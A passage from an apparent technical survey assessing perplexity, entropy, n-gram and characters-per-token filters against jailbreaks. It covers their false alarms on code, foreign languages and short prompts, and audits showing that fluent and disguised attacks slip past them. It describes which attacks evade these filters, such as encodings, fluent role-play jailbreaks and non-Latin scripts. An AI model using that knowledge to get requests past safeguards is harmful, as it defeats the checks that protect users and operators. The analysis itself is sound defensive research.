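Suppose that after "Once upon a" a model gives "time" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 1,000 other tokens, including "spoon". After the raffle sentence, it gives 10,000 surnames 0.0001 each. "Spoon" and any one of the surnames then have the same probability, but their scores differ (for a vocabulary of 50,000):

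| Text | Surprisal | Entropy | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once upon a spoon | 9.21 | 1.02 | 8.19 | 0.76 |
| The winner of the raffle is Mrs Abernathy | 9.21 | 9.21 | 0 | 0 |

A perplexity filter treats the last tokens of the two texts alike, but the corrected score singles out "spoon", which appeared where the model had given another word a 90% probability.

If tokens occurred with the probabilities the model assigns, the score would average zero, because entropy is the expected surprisal. The project's plots show ordinary text close to zero, as predicted. Tokens in an adversarial suffix often scored between 0.5 and 1. The suffix was improbable even where the model had concentrated its probability on a few continuations.

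This correction should remove some false alarms, such as those caused by names and freely chosen numbers. It does not remove those caused by harmless but unexpected words in predictable places. The project's opening example is the first line of *Star Wars* with the word "somewhat" added, and the score flags that word. A typing error in a common phrase would also be flagged. The author presents the score as a promising idea and leaves its validation across models and contexts to future work, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

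Entropy can also serve as a score by itself. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measure it at each token of the user's prompt and compare it with the entropies in the system prompt, which provide a typical level and a typical spread. Their filter then keeps a running total instead of using a fixed window:

new total = max(0, old total + deviation − k)

The deviation is the token's entropy minus the typical level, divided by the typical spread. The allowance k makes the total drift back to zero in ordinary text. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. One token with a deviation of 4 raises the total from zero to 3.5, and seven typical tokens bring it back to zero. A deviation of only 1 sounds the alarm if it lasts for ten tokens. A small but lasting change can therefore raise the total more than one sharp peak. The last point at which the total was zero shows roughly where the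 change began.

The baseline is a weak point in this design because a system prompt is usually a page of tidy instructions, and a user may legitimately write something very different for hundreds of tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues list technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon as harmless material that can have high perplexity.

The entropy filter in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) computes a weighted score from the first ten tokens of the model's answer rather than from the prompt, so the model has to start answering before the filter can act.

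### Counting word pairs

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, object that perplexities from language models are not comparable across models and offer no explanation of why a text scored high. They replaced the language model with a table of counts from a trillion tokens of text. An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens, and their filter uses pairs, or bigrams:

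P(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

In a made-up corpus where "peanut" occurs a million times and "butter" follows it 300,000 times, "butter" has a probability of 0.3 after "peanut" and a surprisal of 1.2. If "gearbox" follows "peanut" twice, its surprisal is 13.1. A pair that never occurs would have infinite surprisal, so models of this kind need a rule that gives unseen pairs a small probability.

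The filter computes the perplexity of each eight-token window and rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of real text passes. This is sounder than using the maximum perplexity from a set of harmful requests, because it fixes the false-alarm rate directly, at least for text similar to the sample used to set the threshold.

This threshold is lenient enough to let a lot of odd text pass. A perplexity of 38,276 corresponds to an average surprisal of 10.6. If ordinary pairs have a surprisal of 5 and very rare ones 16, a window of eight pairs can contain four rare ones and still pass. A bigram model also looks back only one token. "He sat on the bank of England is a country" consists of common pairs, so it would score as fairly ordinary, although GPT-2, which also uses the earlier words, would give parts of it a low probability.

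In return, an analyst can look up in the table the pairs responsible for a prompt's high score and see which kinds of text contain them. Boreiko and colleagues did this for successful jailbreaks and found that effective attacks rely on infrequent pairs. Some of these pairs never occur in the trillion tokens, and some of those that do are typical of computer code or of the discussion site Reddit.

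Pairs that never occur in a trillion tokens are fairly good evidence of artificial text, though a new product name or a misspelling can also produce them. The pairs from code and Reddit are harder for a filter to handle. They are rare in the collection because most of it is other kinds of text, but a programmer or forum user may type them every day. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would therefore put these people's harmless prompts at risk of being flagged first.

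The researchers built the filter mainly to compare attacks by the same standard, so that a string of fragments no longer counts as much as a readable jailbreak. When they adapted well-known attacks to pass it, success rates against safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported. Attacks based on optimization still worked, and did better than those written by language models. The 2023 finding that an optimizer could not satisfy a perplexity filter and break the model at the same time therefore applies only to the optimizer tested that year. A filter on improbable text makes attacks harder, but operators can no longer rely on it to stop them.

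### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a prompt by its number of tokens. This score needs no probabilities and takes the least compute in this family. It is meant to detect harmful text disguised by a cipher or an encoding, which a safety filter may fail to decode even though the protected model can.

The score works because of how tokenizers cut text into tokens. The usual method for building a tokenizer, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. Common words end up as single tokens, but enciphered words are too rare for that, so the tokenizer builds them from short pieces. In the paper's illustration, a 613-character passage from a famous speech takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token.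 After a cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for that tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token.

For their test, the two researchers took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and numbers), with the letter-shifting cipher, backwards, and with digits in place of similar-looking letters.

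| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, all disguises | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is an inference from the published figures. When the researchers compared ordinary prompts with one disguise at a time, each tokenizer's accuracy was the same for four of the five disguises (99.6% for GPT-4o's tokenizer). Reversed text was slightly harder to detect. The errors in the other four comparisons were probably the same few ordinary prompts. Since ordinary prompts made up about half of each comparison, a 0.4% overall error rate would mean that about 0.8% of them caused a false alarm.

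These rates are much lower than those of the 2023 perplexity filters, but the task is easier. Nearly all the disguised prompts in the test were ordinary prompts from public datasets, so the accuracy measures how well the score detects disguise. The score would flag a pupil's cipher puzzle or a developer's question about what a Base64 string contains just as it would flag an attacker's prompt. The test included no adversarial suffixes, which are a different kind of text and often have whole words among the fragments.

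Zychlinski and Kainan also found that, with three small reference models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate disguised prompts from ordinary ones, but the two scores together did. One possible reason is that disguised text can be highly predictable even when most people can't read it. For example, if a tokenizer groups binary digits in threes, only eight different tokens can occur, so a model that has picked up the pattern can assign a perplexity of about 8 or less.

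To detect disguised passages inside ordinary text, the researchers apply the threshold to a sliding window of five tokens. This keeps the surrounding text from diluting the score, but brings back the problem with short windows. With tokenizers that give every digit its own token, a phone number scores about 1, far below any threshold in the table.

Languages cause a more basic difficulty. Chinese writes in one or two characters what English writes in five or ten, so even an efficient tokenizer gives Chinese few characters per token. Arabic scores low too. On such text, the researchers saw a sharp drop in the score's ability to tell ordinary writing from disguised writing, and they added a second test to recognize it. They run the prompt through the old GPT-2 tokenizer, which had little text in other scripts to learn from, turn each token back into text separately, and add up the lengths:

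ratio = total length of the separately decoded tokens / length of the prompt

The ratio is 1 for English, including English encoded in Base64 or with shifted letters. GPT-2 often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one meaningless symbol. The Chinese for "How are you?" has three characters and takes six tokens, so its ratio is at least 2. If the ratio is above 1, the characters-per-token threshold does not apply to that script.

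This avoids false alarms by exempting those languages instead of scoring them better. Disguised attacks in Chinese or Arabic therefore go unexamined, and the researchers don't address them because they know of no firm evidence that such attacks succeed. The exemption also depends on the script, not on how well the tokenizer handles the language. A language written in plain Latin letters but scarce in the tokenizer's training text can break into short tokens and still have a ratio of 1, so the English threshold applies to it in full. The tests used only English prompts, so they did not measure the false-alarm rate for such languages.

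## Harmless prompts that look unusual: code, foreign languages, short phrases and long documents

A harmless prompt gets a high perplexity whenever the reference model predicts its tokens badly. Among their harmless prompts, Alon and Kamfonas found high scores mainly for single words and short phrases, especially those with non-English words, formulas, code, misspellings or odd symbols. The reasons for the high scores differ, so a remedy for one kind of prompt often doesn't help with another. For example, a better reference model can lower the perplexity of Swedish text, but not that of a random serial number, which no model can predict.

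### Text unlike the training data

A language model gives high probabilities to text like its training data, which for GPT-2 was mostly English web pages. The Swedish question "Var ligger stationen?" ("Where is the station?") is as ordinary as its English translation. But if GPT-2 gave its tokens an average surprisal of 7 (an invented figure), its perplexity would be about 1,100, and a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag it. A model trained on a lot of Swedish might give an average surprisal of 3.2, for a perplexity of about 25.

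Recent defences can still have this problem. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes one that computes perplexity with GPT-2 and treats a very high value as a possible sign of encoded or otherwise abnormal input.

Subject matter also affects perplexity within English. Using Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured an average perplexity of 20.1 for ordinary financial texts and 13.3 for texts from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection based on Wikipedia. Perplexity varied widely among the financial texts, with a standard deviation of 13.9. Both averages are far below a threshold of 1,000, but an operator who kept lowering the threshold would start flagging financial texts well before HotpotQA texts.

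### Words in many pieces

Splitting a word into many tokens, as GPT-2's tokenizer does with Chinese, does not raise perplexity by itself. Suppose a word has a total surprisal of 12 nats, however it is split. As a single token it has a perplexity of about 163,000, but as four tokens it averages 3 nats per token and has a perplexity of only about 20. A split word has high perplexity only if the model also predicts the pieces badly, which is likely in a language that was scarce in its training data.

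Splitting also changes how much text a window covers. Ten tokens cover about seven or eight English words, but only five Chinese characters if each character takes two tokens. A windowed filter then averages over very little text, so one unusual name has more influence on the result.

Variable names cause a related problem. A tokenizer might split "usrCfgTmpDir" into five or six fragments that the model has little basis for predicting the first time. When the name reappears, the model can use the earlier occurrence, and the surprisal drops. A three-line snippet can therefore have a higher perplexity than the complete file it came from.

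Researchers who use token probabilities to detect machine-written text have had the same problem. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) attributes the weak results of two established detectors in some languages to fragmented tokenization, which makes their probability estimates less stable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left Swahili and Finnish out of one of their jailbreak tests to avoid extreme tokenization effects. This made the experiment cleaner, but a filter in a public chatbot receives prompts in both languages.

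### Mixed languages, misspellings and learners' English

A multilingual reference model only partly solves the problem for people who mix languages. A German speaker might ask, "Can you erklären this Fehlermeldung?" ("Can you explain this error message?"). A model that predicts both English and German well may still give a low probability to each switch between them.

A 20-token message might have 16 tokens with a surprisal of 3 and four tokens, at the switches, with a surprisal of 9. Its average surprisal would be 4.2 and its perplexity 67, compared with 20 without the switches. If all four switches fell within ten tokens, that window would have a perplexity of about 221. Neither value reaches a threshold of 1,000, but an operator who chose the threshold from plain English requests could easily have set it lower.

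Misspellings also raise perplexity, since a wrong letter usually splits a common word into rarer tokens. The effect of non-native English is harder to predict. Grammatical errors and unusual word choices raise perplexity, but a learner who writes short sentences with common words may score lower than a native speaker with a large vocabulary.

### Random strings, formulas and logs

Some harmless text is unpredictable by design. Session identifiers and file checksums often consist of random hexadecimal digits, each of which can take 16 values. Even a perfect reference model can give the correct digit a probability of only 1 in 16 on average. The perplexity then depends on how many digits the tokenizer puts into one token:

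| Digits per token | Lowest average perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 4,096 |

A newer reference model can make this problem worse. The four recent tokenizers that Zychlinski and Kainan tested have vocabularies of about 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-2. A larger vocabulary can include longer tokens, and a random string split into fewer, longer tokens has a higher perplexity.

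Formulas and logs are partly predictable. A log repeats the same words on every line, so its later lines may have low perplexity, apart from the times, addresses and identifiers. A formula follows rules, but the training data of an English-trained model may include few similar ones, and a short formula provides little context.

Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues write in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* that detectors, including perplexity filters, struggle with parts of prompts that are harmless but not natural language. They tested 14 models with 40 attack prompts and no harmless ones, so their experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

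Nguyen and colleagues propose converting such parts into ordinary language before a detector checks the prompt. For instance, a filter would decode a Base64 string and examine the resulting text. This could make harmless strings look less unusual and reveal the content of harmful ones. It would not help with checksums or random identifiers, which contain no hidden text to recover. They left building and testing the converter to future work.

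### Short phrases

The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict even if they are perfectly ordinary, because almost anything could come next. Suppose the first two scored tokens have a surprisal of 8 each and all later ones have a surprisal of 3:

| Scored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,981 |
| 4 | 245 |
| 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 22 |

The prompt "resize jpeg photo" could exceed a perplexity threshold of 1,000 even though it contains no rare words. A longer message with the same opening would easily stay below the threshold.

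Operators who only want to catch ordinary suffix attacks can exempt very short prompts without missing many attacks. Alon and Kamfonas point out that these attacks are long, while many of their harmless prompts with huge perplexities were very short. A filter that ignored prompts of fewer than 15 tokens would still examine every attack with a 20-token suffix. It would need to count the length of the whole conversation, though, because otherwise a long exchange of short messages would go unchecked.

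A filter can also score each message as a continuation of the conversation. After the question "Which file format do you need?", the answer "jpeg" is fairly predictable. The context also gives one-word replies such as "thanks" a perplexity, which they lack when the filter scores them alone.

### Long documents

Length affects whole-prompt and windowed scores in opposite ways. A whole-prompt average varies less as the text gets longer, because unusually high and low surprisals tend to balance out. If surprisals vary independently around a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 3, about 95% of texts have a perplexity in these ranges:

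| Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 134 |
| 100 | 11 to 37 |
| 10,000 | 18.9 to 21.3 |

Real surprisals are uneven and depend on each other, so the true ranges are wider, but they still narrow in the same way as the text gets longer. Long English documents are therefore unlikely to trigger a whole-prompt filter by chance. Length doesn't protect unusual kinds of text from false alarms, because their average surprisal settles at a different level. A machine log with an average surprisal of 7.5 has a perplexity of about 1,800 whether it has 500 tokens or 50,000.

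A windowed filter, by contrast, raises more false alarms as documents get longer. If a harmless window exceeds the threshold with probability p, and the windows are independent, the false-alarm rate for a document with m windows is:

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

For p = 0.0005, or one window in 2,000, this gives:

| Windows | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
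| 10,000 | 99.3% |

With ten-token windows, the third row represents a document of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words. The filter would rarely flag a pasted paragraph, but it would flag about two in five documents of this length.

Windows in a real document are not independent. A table of part numbers, for example, can fill ten windows in a row. If one window in 2,000 still exceeds the threshold on average, but always in runs of ten, only about 5% of 1,000-window documents contain such a run. If all the windows in a document exceeded the threshold together or not at all, 0.05% of documents would contain a window above it. Dependence can't raise this share above 50%, because the documents average only 0.5 windows above the threshold.

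The overall rate can be lower because the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of document. Suppose that 5% of documents are technical and their windows exceed the threshold one time in 100, while windows in other documents never do. The average is again one in 2,000. Among documents with 1,000 windows, the filter flags nearly all the technical ones and none of the others. The overall rate is 5% instead of 39%, but engineers who send technical documents can hardly use the system.

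An operator could raise the threshold for longer documents. To keep false alarms at 1% for a document with 1,000 independent windows, the threshold must be high enough that only about one harmless window in 100,000 exceeds it. The filter would then miss suffixes whose perplexity lies between the old threshold and the new one. The operator could instead require several consecutive windows to exceed the threshold. This prevents alarms from isolated unusual windows, but not from the table of part numbers, and it can miss a short suffix.

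### Measured false-alarm rates

The published false-alarm rates come from very different harmless texts and filters, so they can't show which users are affected most. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, filters flagged up to about one in ten ordinary English instructions. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google's researchers set the threshold so that the filter flagged only 1% of harmless e-mails, which were ordinary spam. At that threshold, it caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on one Gemini model and 69% on another. The researchers warn that one threshold and window length may not suit every topic. The 1% rate applies only to text like those e-mails.

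Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested harder harmless prompts, taken from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in several languages, and OpenOrca, a set of instructions that they treated as English. In the first condition, they chose prompts with perplexities similar to those of fluent attacks. In the other two, they aimed for perplexities two and three times as high. All three conditions used the same 724 attacks. They used Llama-2-7B as the reference model and windows of 15 tokens.

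| Perplexity of harmless prompts, relative to fluent attacks | Windowed perplexity: false alarms | Recall | Entropy filter: false alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 37% | 82% | 29% | 84% |
| Twice as high | 49% | 80% | 20% | 83% |
| Three times as high | 99% | 100% | 18% | 84% |

The 99% is partly due to the researchers choosing the threshold that maximized F1 in each condition. F1 resembles F2 but weights precision and recall equally. With 724 attacks and 765 harmless prompts, a filter that flags everything has an F1 of 65%, so when the scores separate the groups poorly, flagging nearly everything can give the highest F1. In real traffic, where attacks are much rarer, maximizing F1 would give a different threshold.

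The entropy filter, which adds up lasting changes in the model's uncertainty, did better. Alshaalan and Rodrigues explain that harmless text can be improbable throughout without causing such a change. Even the entropy filter's lowest false-alarm rate, 18%, would be far too high for a filter that blocks prompts. These rates don't represent average traffic, because the researchers chose prompts with high perplexity. They also give no separate figures for each language.

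Perplexity filters also handle image-generation prompts poorly. Many of these prompts are lists of subjects, styles and camera terms with little grammar. In *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), a perplexity filter with a threshold of 400 flagged harmless image prompts about as often as harmful ones. At a threshold of 1,000, it flagged fewer than a fifth of each group.

Unusual text can cause false alarms even in detectors that don't use perplexity. *Bergeron* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of whether a prompt was safe. They flagged more than 70% of the safe prompts in two categories: normal requests followed by strange letters and symbols, and prompts that switched abruptly to another language. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have trained the models to respond cautiously to these forms because attackers often use them.

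No study discussed here reports a perplexity filter's false-alarm rate for code alone, a single foreign language, mixed-language messages or non-native English, or how the rate changes with document length. The mechanisms above make a higher rate likely for most of these, but we can't tell from them how much higher it would be with a particular model and threshold.

### The cost of a newer model or a higher threshold

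Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared six reference models on their main benchmark. The best windowed filter ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 77% of the time with Llama-2-7B and 91% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was only 85%, the same as with Vicuna-7B from 2023. The researchers chose different harmless prompts for each model to match the attacks' perplexities, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a newer model would help the same users.

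A reference model that predicts more kinds of text well causes fewer false alarms, but it also gives lower perplexity to attacks written in those kinds of text, so the filter can miss some it would otherwise have caught. For example, a model that has learned the patterns of Base64 gives lower perplexity to both a developer's harmless question and a harmful request in that encoding. This may be why perplexity from small recent models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, did not clearly separate out the disguised prompts in Zychlinski and Kainan's test.

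The cost of a higher threshold can be estimated from Alon and Kamfonas's results. They published F2 scores for thresholds of 400 and 1,000, both with and without the human-written jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks all had perplexities too low for either threshold. Each pair of scores therefore gives two equations, which can be solved for the number of attacks caught and the number of false alarms:

| Threshold | Suffix attacks caught, of 359 | Harmless prompts flagged, of about 26,000 |
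|---|---|---|
| 400 | Nearly all | About 270 |
| 1,000 | About 335 | About 50 |

The last figure is rough because the published scores are rounded, and it could be anywhere from 20 to 90. It is lower than the 150 calculated earlier because that calculation assumed the simple filter caught as many attacks as the trained classifier. Raising the threshold from 400 to 1,000 therefore prevents roughly 200 false alarms but lets through about 25 more suffix attacks. It makes no difference to the fluent attacks that Pratap and colleagues tested, since their perplexity filter missed them at all five thresholds.

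### Separate thresholds for different groups

An operator could raise the threshold only for the languages or formats that need it. To illustrate the drawback, suppose that 95% of harmless prompts are in English and 5% are in another language, B. Suppose also that typical perplexities are 20 for harmless English prompts, 148 for harmless prompts in B and 2,981 for suffix attacks in either language, and that the natural logarithm of perplexity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

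| Rule | Threshold | False alarms, English | False alarms, B | Recall, English | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 1,000 | 0.005% | 2.8% | 86% | 86% |
| Flag 0.1% of all harmless prompts | 1,170 | 0.002% | 2.0% | 83% | 83% |
| Flag 0.1% in each language | 440 for English, 3,260 for B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 97% | 46% |
| One threshold high enough for B | 3,260 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 46% | 46% |

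An operator who adds language B to the reference set in proportion to its traffic gets the second rule. The overall false alarm rate is exactly on target, but speakers of B still have a 2% rate because they make up so little of the traffic. Protecting them with a single threshold cuts recall to 46% for everyone.

Separate thresholds keep recall high in English, but more than half the attacks in B get through. Attackers can choose their language, so overall recall could fall towards the figure for B. The filter must also identify the language before picking a threshold, which is difficult when a message is only three words long or mixes languages. Separate thresholds for code and prose have the same difficulty when a user pastes ten lines of code into a letter.

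Filters that use examples of attacks may need fewer separate thresholds. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares the meaning of each prompt with stored English attacks. On one set of typical jailbreaks, its score for ranking attacks above harmless prompts (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.993 in English and between 0.847 and 0.884 after translation. A single threshold kept false alarms within strict limits in most of the cross-language tests.

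Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, broadened the training examples instead. They trained a classifier on 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks in 11 languages. It reached an F1 of 98.5%, and an average of 97.1% in languages not in its training data. This is encouraging, but F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it doesn't show how often the classifier flags harmless prompts in any one language. The researchers also created the non-English examples by machine translation from English, which is unlikely to reproduce the spelling mistakes and language switches of real users.

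### How an average can hide a high rate

With the fixed threshold of 1,000 in the invented example, the overall false-alarm rate is only about 0.15%, but the rate for speakers of B is almost twenty times as high. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day in B would get a false alarm about every other day, while someone who sends as many in English would get one about every three years.

There could be a similar difference in Alon and Kamfonas's data. About 50 false alarms among 26,000 harmless prompts is a rate of 0.2%, but only about 1,050 of those prompts were messages from real chatbot conversations. If all the false alarms were among those messages, their rate would be almost 5%. The published scores don't show which prompts caused the false alarms, but short conversational phrases were among the prompts with the highest perplexities.

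Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false-alarm rates separately for each language and domain. This takes many harmless examples from every group. For example, an operator would need to test about 3,000 harmless Finnish prompts without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate for Finnish is below 0.1%.

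## Harmful prompts that look ordinary: fluent and paraphrased attacks

A perplexity filter can separate a jailbreak from harmless prompts only if the jailbreak has a higher perplexity than nearly all of them. Jailbreaks with adversarial suffixes often do, but those in fluent prose usually don't, so any threshold low enough to catch most fluent jailbreaks would also flag many harmless prompts.

### When a threshold can separate two groups

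Suppose that the natural logarithm of perplexity has a normal distribution among harmless prompts, with a mean of 3 (a perplexity of about 20) and a standard deviation of 1. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at a perplexity of about 206. If the attacks have the same spread but their mean is d standard deviations higher, then

recall = Φ(d − 2.33)

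where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. The result depends heavily on d:

| Attacks compared with harmless prompts | d | Typical perplexity of attacks | Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate needed to catch half the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5 | 2,981 | 99.6% | Almost 0% |
| Partly overlapping | 1 | 55 | 9% | 16% |
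| Fully overlapping | 0 | 20 | 1% | 50% |
| Inverted | −1 | 7.4 | 0.04% | 84% |

In the second row, a typical attack has almost three times the perplexity of a typical harmless prompt, yet the filter misses more than 90% of attacks. In the third row, the filter does no better than flagging prompts at random. In the last row, it flags harmless prompts about 20 times as often as attacks.

An operator who knew that attacks had unusually low perplexity could reverse the filter and flag low values. In the inverted case, this would raise recall to 9% with the same 1% false alarm rate, but it would miss the suffix attacks. NVIDIA's rule is roughly similar, since it flags long prompts with low perplexity.

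### Overlap in measured scores

In measured perplexity scores, attacks can overlap with harmless prompts or even score lower. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, compared their own detector with a perplexity baseline. They report the baseline's AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt (0.5 is chance).

The perplexities of one large group of human-written jailbreaks overlapped almost completely with those of the harmless prompts, and the AUC for telling them apart was between 0.49 and 0.53 on six chat models. This agrees with the earlier result that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of 23 human-written jailbreaks.

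For AutoDAN, a program that generates readable attacks, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.82. Under the assumptions of the table above, AUC = Φ(d/√2), so these values correspond to a recall of only about 6% to 15% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Recall can be this low despite a moderately good AUC because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all harmless prompts. Real scores aren't exactly normal, so the true recall could be higher or lower.

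Chen and colleagues also found that one type of attack, which uses input poorly covered by safety training, almost always had lower perplexity than harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.007 on one model and 0.027 on another. On the first model, this means the harmless prompt had the higher perplexity in 99.3% of pairs. A filter that flagged low perplexity instead of high would have done very well on this data.

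A jailbreak may have low perplexity for several reasons. Role-play prompts tend to be long, so the hard-to-predict opening has little effect on the per-token average. Popular ones have circulated online for years and may be in the reference model's training data. Other jailbreaks come from language models, which tend to write text to which similar models assign high probability.

### An audit with no detections in 3,000 records

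Pratap and colleagues tested whether six published defences work on fluent attacks. For each defence, they wrote down the assumption behind it and predicted what would happen if the assumption were false. For perplexity filtering, they predicted that the filter would detect almost no attacks at any threshold.

They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub, and added some of their own. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the safeguards of a commercial service. A version of Llama Guard classified each answer as harmful or not, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

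The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, and 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Model | Success rate with no defence | Success rate with the filter | Successful records with the filter, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52% | 260 |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 11% | 55 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 1.2% | 6 |
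| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The 3,000 tests used only 100 different prompts, each run on six models and scored at five thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than tests of 3,000 independent prompts. A prompt that passes the lowest threshold also passes the other four, so those add no information. A prompt's perplexity is also the same whichever model answers it, unless each model computes its own scores. The filter therefore missed 100 different prompts, and its true recall could be as high as 3%. If it had missed 3,000 independent prompts, the limit would have been 0.1%.

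The audit's filter also differs from the one it stands in for, Alon and Kamfonas's filter, which scores the whole prompt. Pratap and colleagues used what they call a token-ratio detector, with ten-token windows and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. They don't define the ratio, so it is hard to tell how strict these thresholds are.

The researchers also write that the token-ratio heuristic filtered 803 records, about 27%, "without any above-threshold signal", which is hard to reconcile with zero detections. If the defence blocked those records, it acted on more than a quarter of the attacks. The figure may instead refer to a label with no effect. A rule that used only the prompt and a single reference model would give the same result for all six protected models, so the total would be a multiple of six. Since 803 is not, the rule presumably also used something else.

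### Noise and the missing harmless prompts

The success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%, and on Gemma 4 it rose from zero to 5%. A filter that never acts can't cause such changes, so they must come from something else, such as random variation in the models' answers or in the judge's verdicts. The experiment's summary mentions "offline scoring", which suggests that the researchers scored one set of answers five times. But DeepSeek-r1 had six successes, which isn't a multiple of five, so at least some of the recorded outcomes changed between thresholds.

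The 13-point drop on Phi-4, from 24 to 11 successes out of 100, is almost as large as the biggest harmful effect in the audit. That effect was a 14-point rise, from 24% to 38%, under a different defence that randomly changed characters in the prompts. Pratap and colleagues call the rise statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.016 for the drop, even though the filter reportedly did nothing. Either the results vary more than the test assumes or the two conditions differed in some other way. Either way, the smaller differences between defences in this audit deserve little weight.

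This noise doesn't affect the detection count, which depends only on the scores. The researchers also write that the attacks scored below the harmless average, so no threshold could restore detection without discarding most harmless traffic. However, they publish no perplexity values and ran no harmless prompts through this filter. Zero detections can't show that the attacks scored lower, because a high threshold can also miss every attack when the two groups' scores only overlap. In the invented example, a threshold of 1,000 catches 0.18% of the partly overlapping attacks, so it would miss every attack in a set of 100 about five times in six.

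### A second test with ordinary perplexity

A different test supports the audit's main result with a better-documented filter. In *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, Llama-2-7B served as the reference model. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a collection of plain harmful requests. They sent nine sets of attacks to Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the results for some of the sets:

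| Attacks | Passed the filter | Succeeded without the filter | Succeeded with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes (GCG) | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| 1,000 jailbreaks collected online | 100% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Readable attacks from AutoDAN | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Readable attacks from LLM-Fuzzer | 100% | 49% | 48% |
| 315 prompts in Bengali | 100% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Conversations generated by X-Teaming | 100% | 91% | 96% |
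| Average of all nine sets | 95.8% | 23.7% | 23.9% |

The filter flagged 38% of the suffix attacks and nothing in the other eight sets. The thousand jailbreaks collected online are especially useful evidence because people had shared them and there are ten times as many as in the audit. The small increases in success are probably chance, since some attacks, such as X-Teaming, write new messages in each run.

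The 38% detection rate for suffix attacks is much lower than the nearly complete detection in the 2023 tests by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, who set the threshold by the same rule. One odd request may again have made the threshold too high.

The Bengali prompts may have passed because their characters split into several tokens, some of them easy to predict, which kept their average perplexity low. The result suggests that this filter would rarely flag harmless Bengali prompts either, although the researchers didn't test any.

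They did test 1,000 harmless English prompts that sound harmful. The perplexity filter raised the fewest false alarms of all the defences compared, while a defence that asked a language model to judge the prompts flagged 22% of them. The perplexity filter also let through the largest share of attacks. Both results are what one would expect from a filter that hardly ever flags fluent English.

### Passing the filter and getting an answer

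An attack that passes a filter still has to work on the model. In the audit, four of the six models refused all 100 attacks even with no defence. With the filter in place, 2,654 of the 3,000 records passed the filter but failed against the model. Three quarters of the 346 successes were against Granite 4.1, so the total reflects that model more than the filter.

The same difference appears in *SoK*, where all 1,000 jailbreaks collected online passed the filter but only 78 succeeded. Counting flagged attacks can also overstate a filter's benefit. The filter flagged 38 of 100 suffix attacks but reduced successes only from 13 to 10, because most of the flagged attacks would have failed anyway. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested defences for simulated household robots, reports both rates for this reason.

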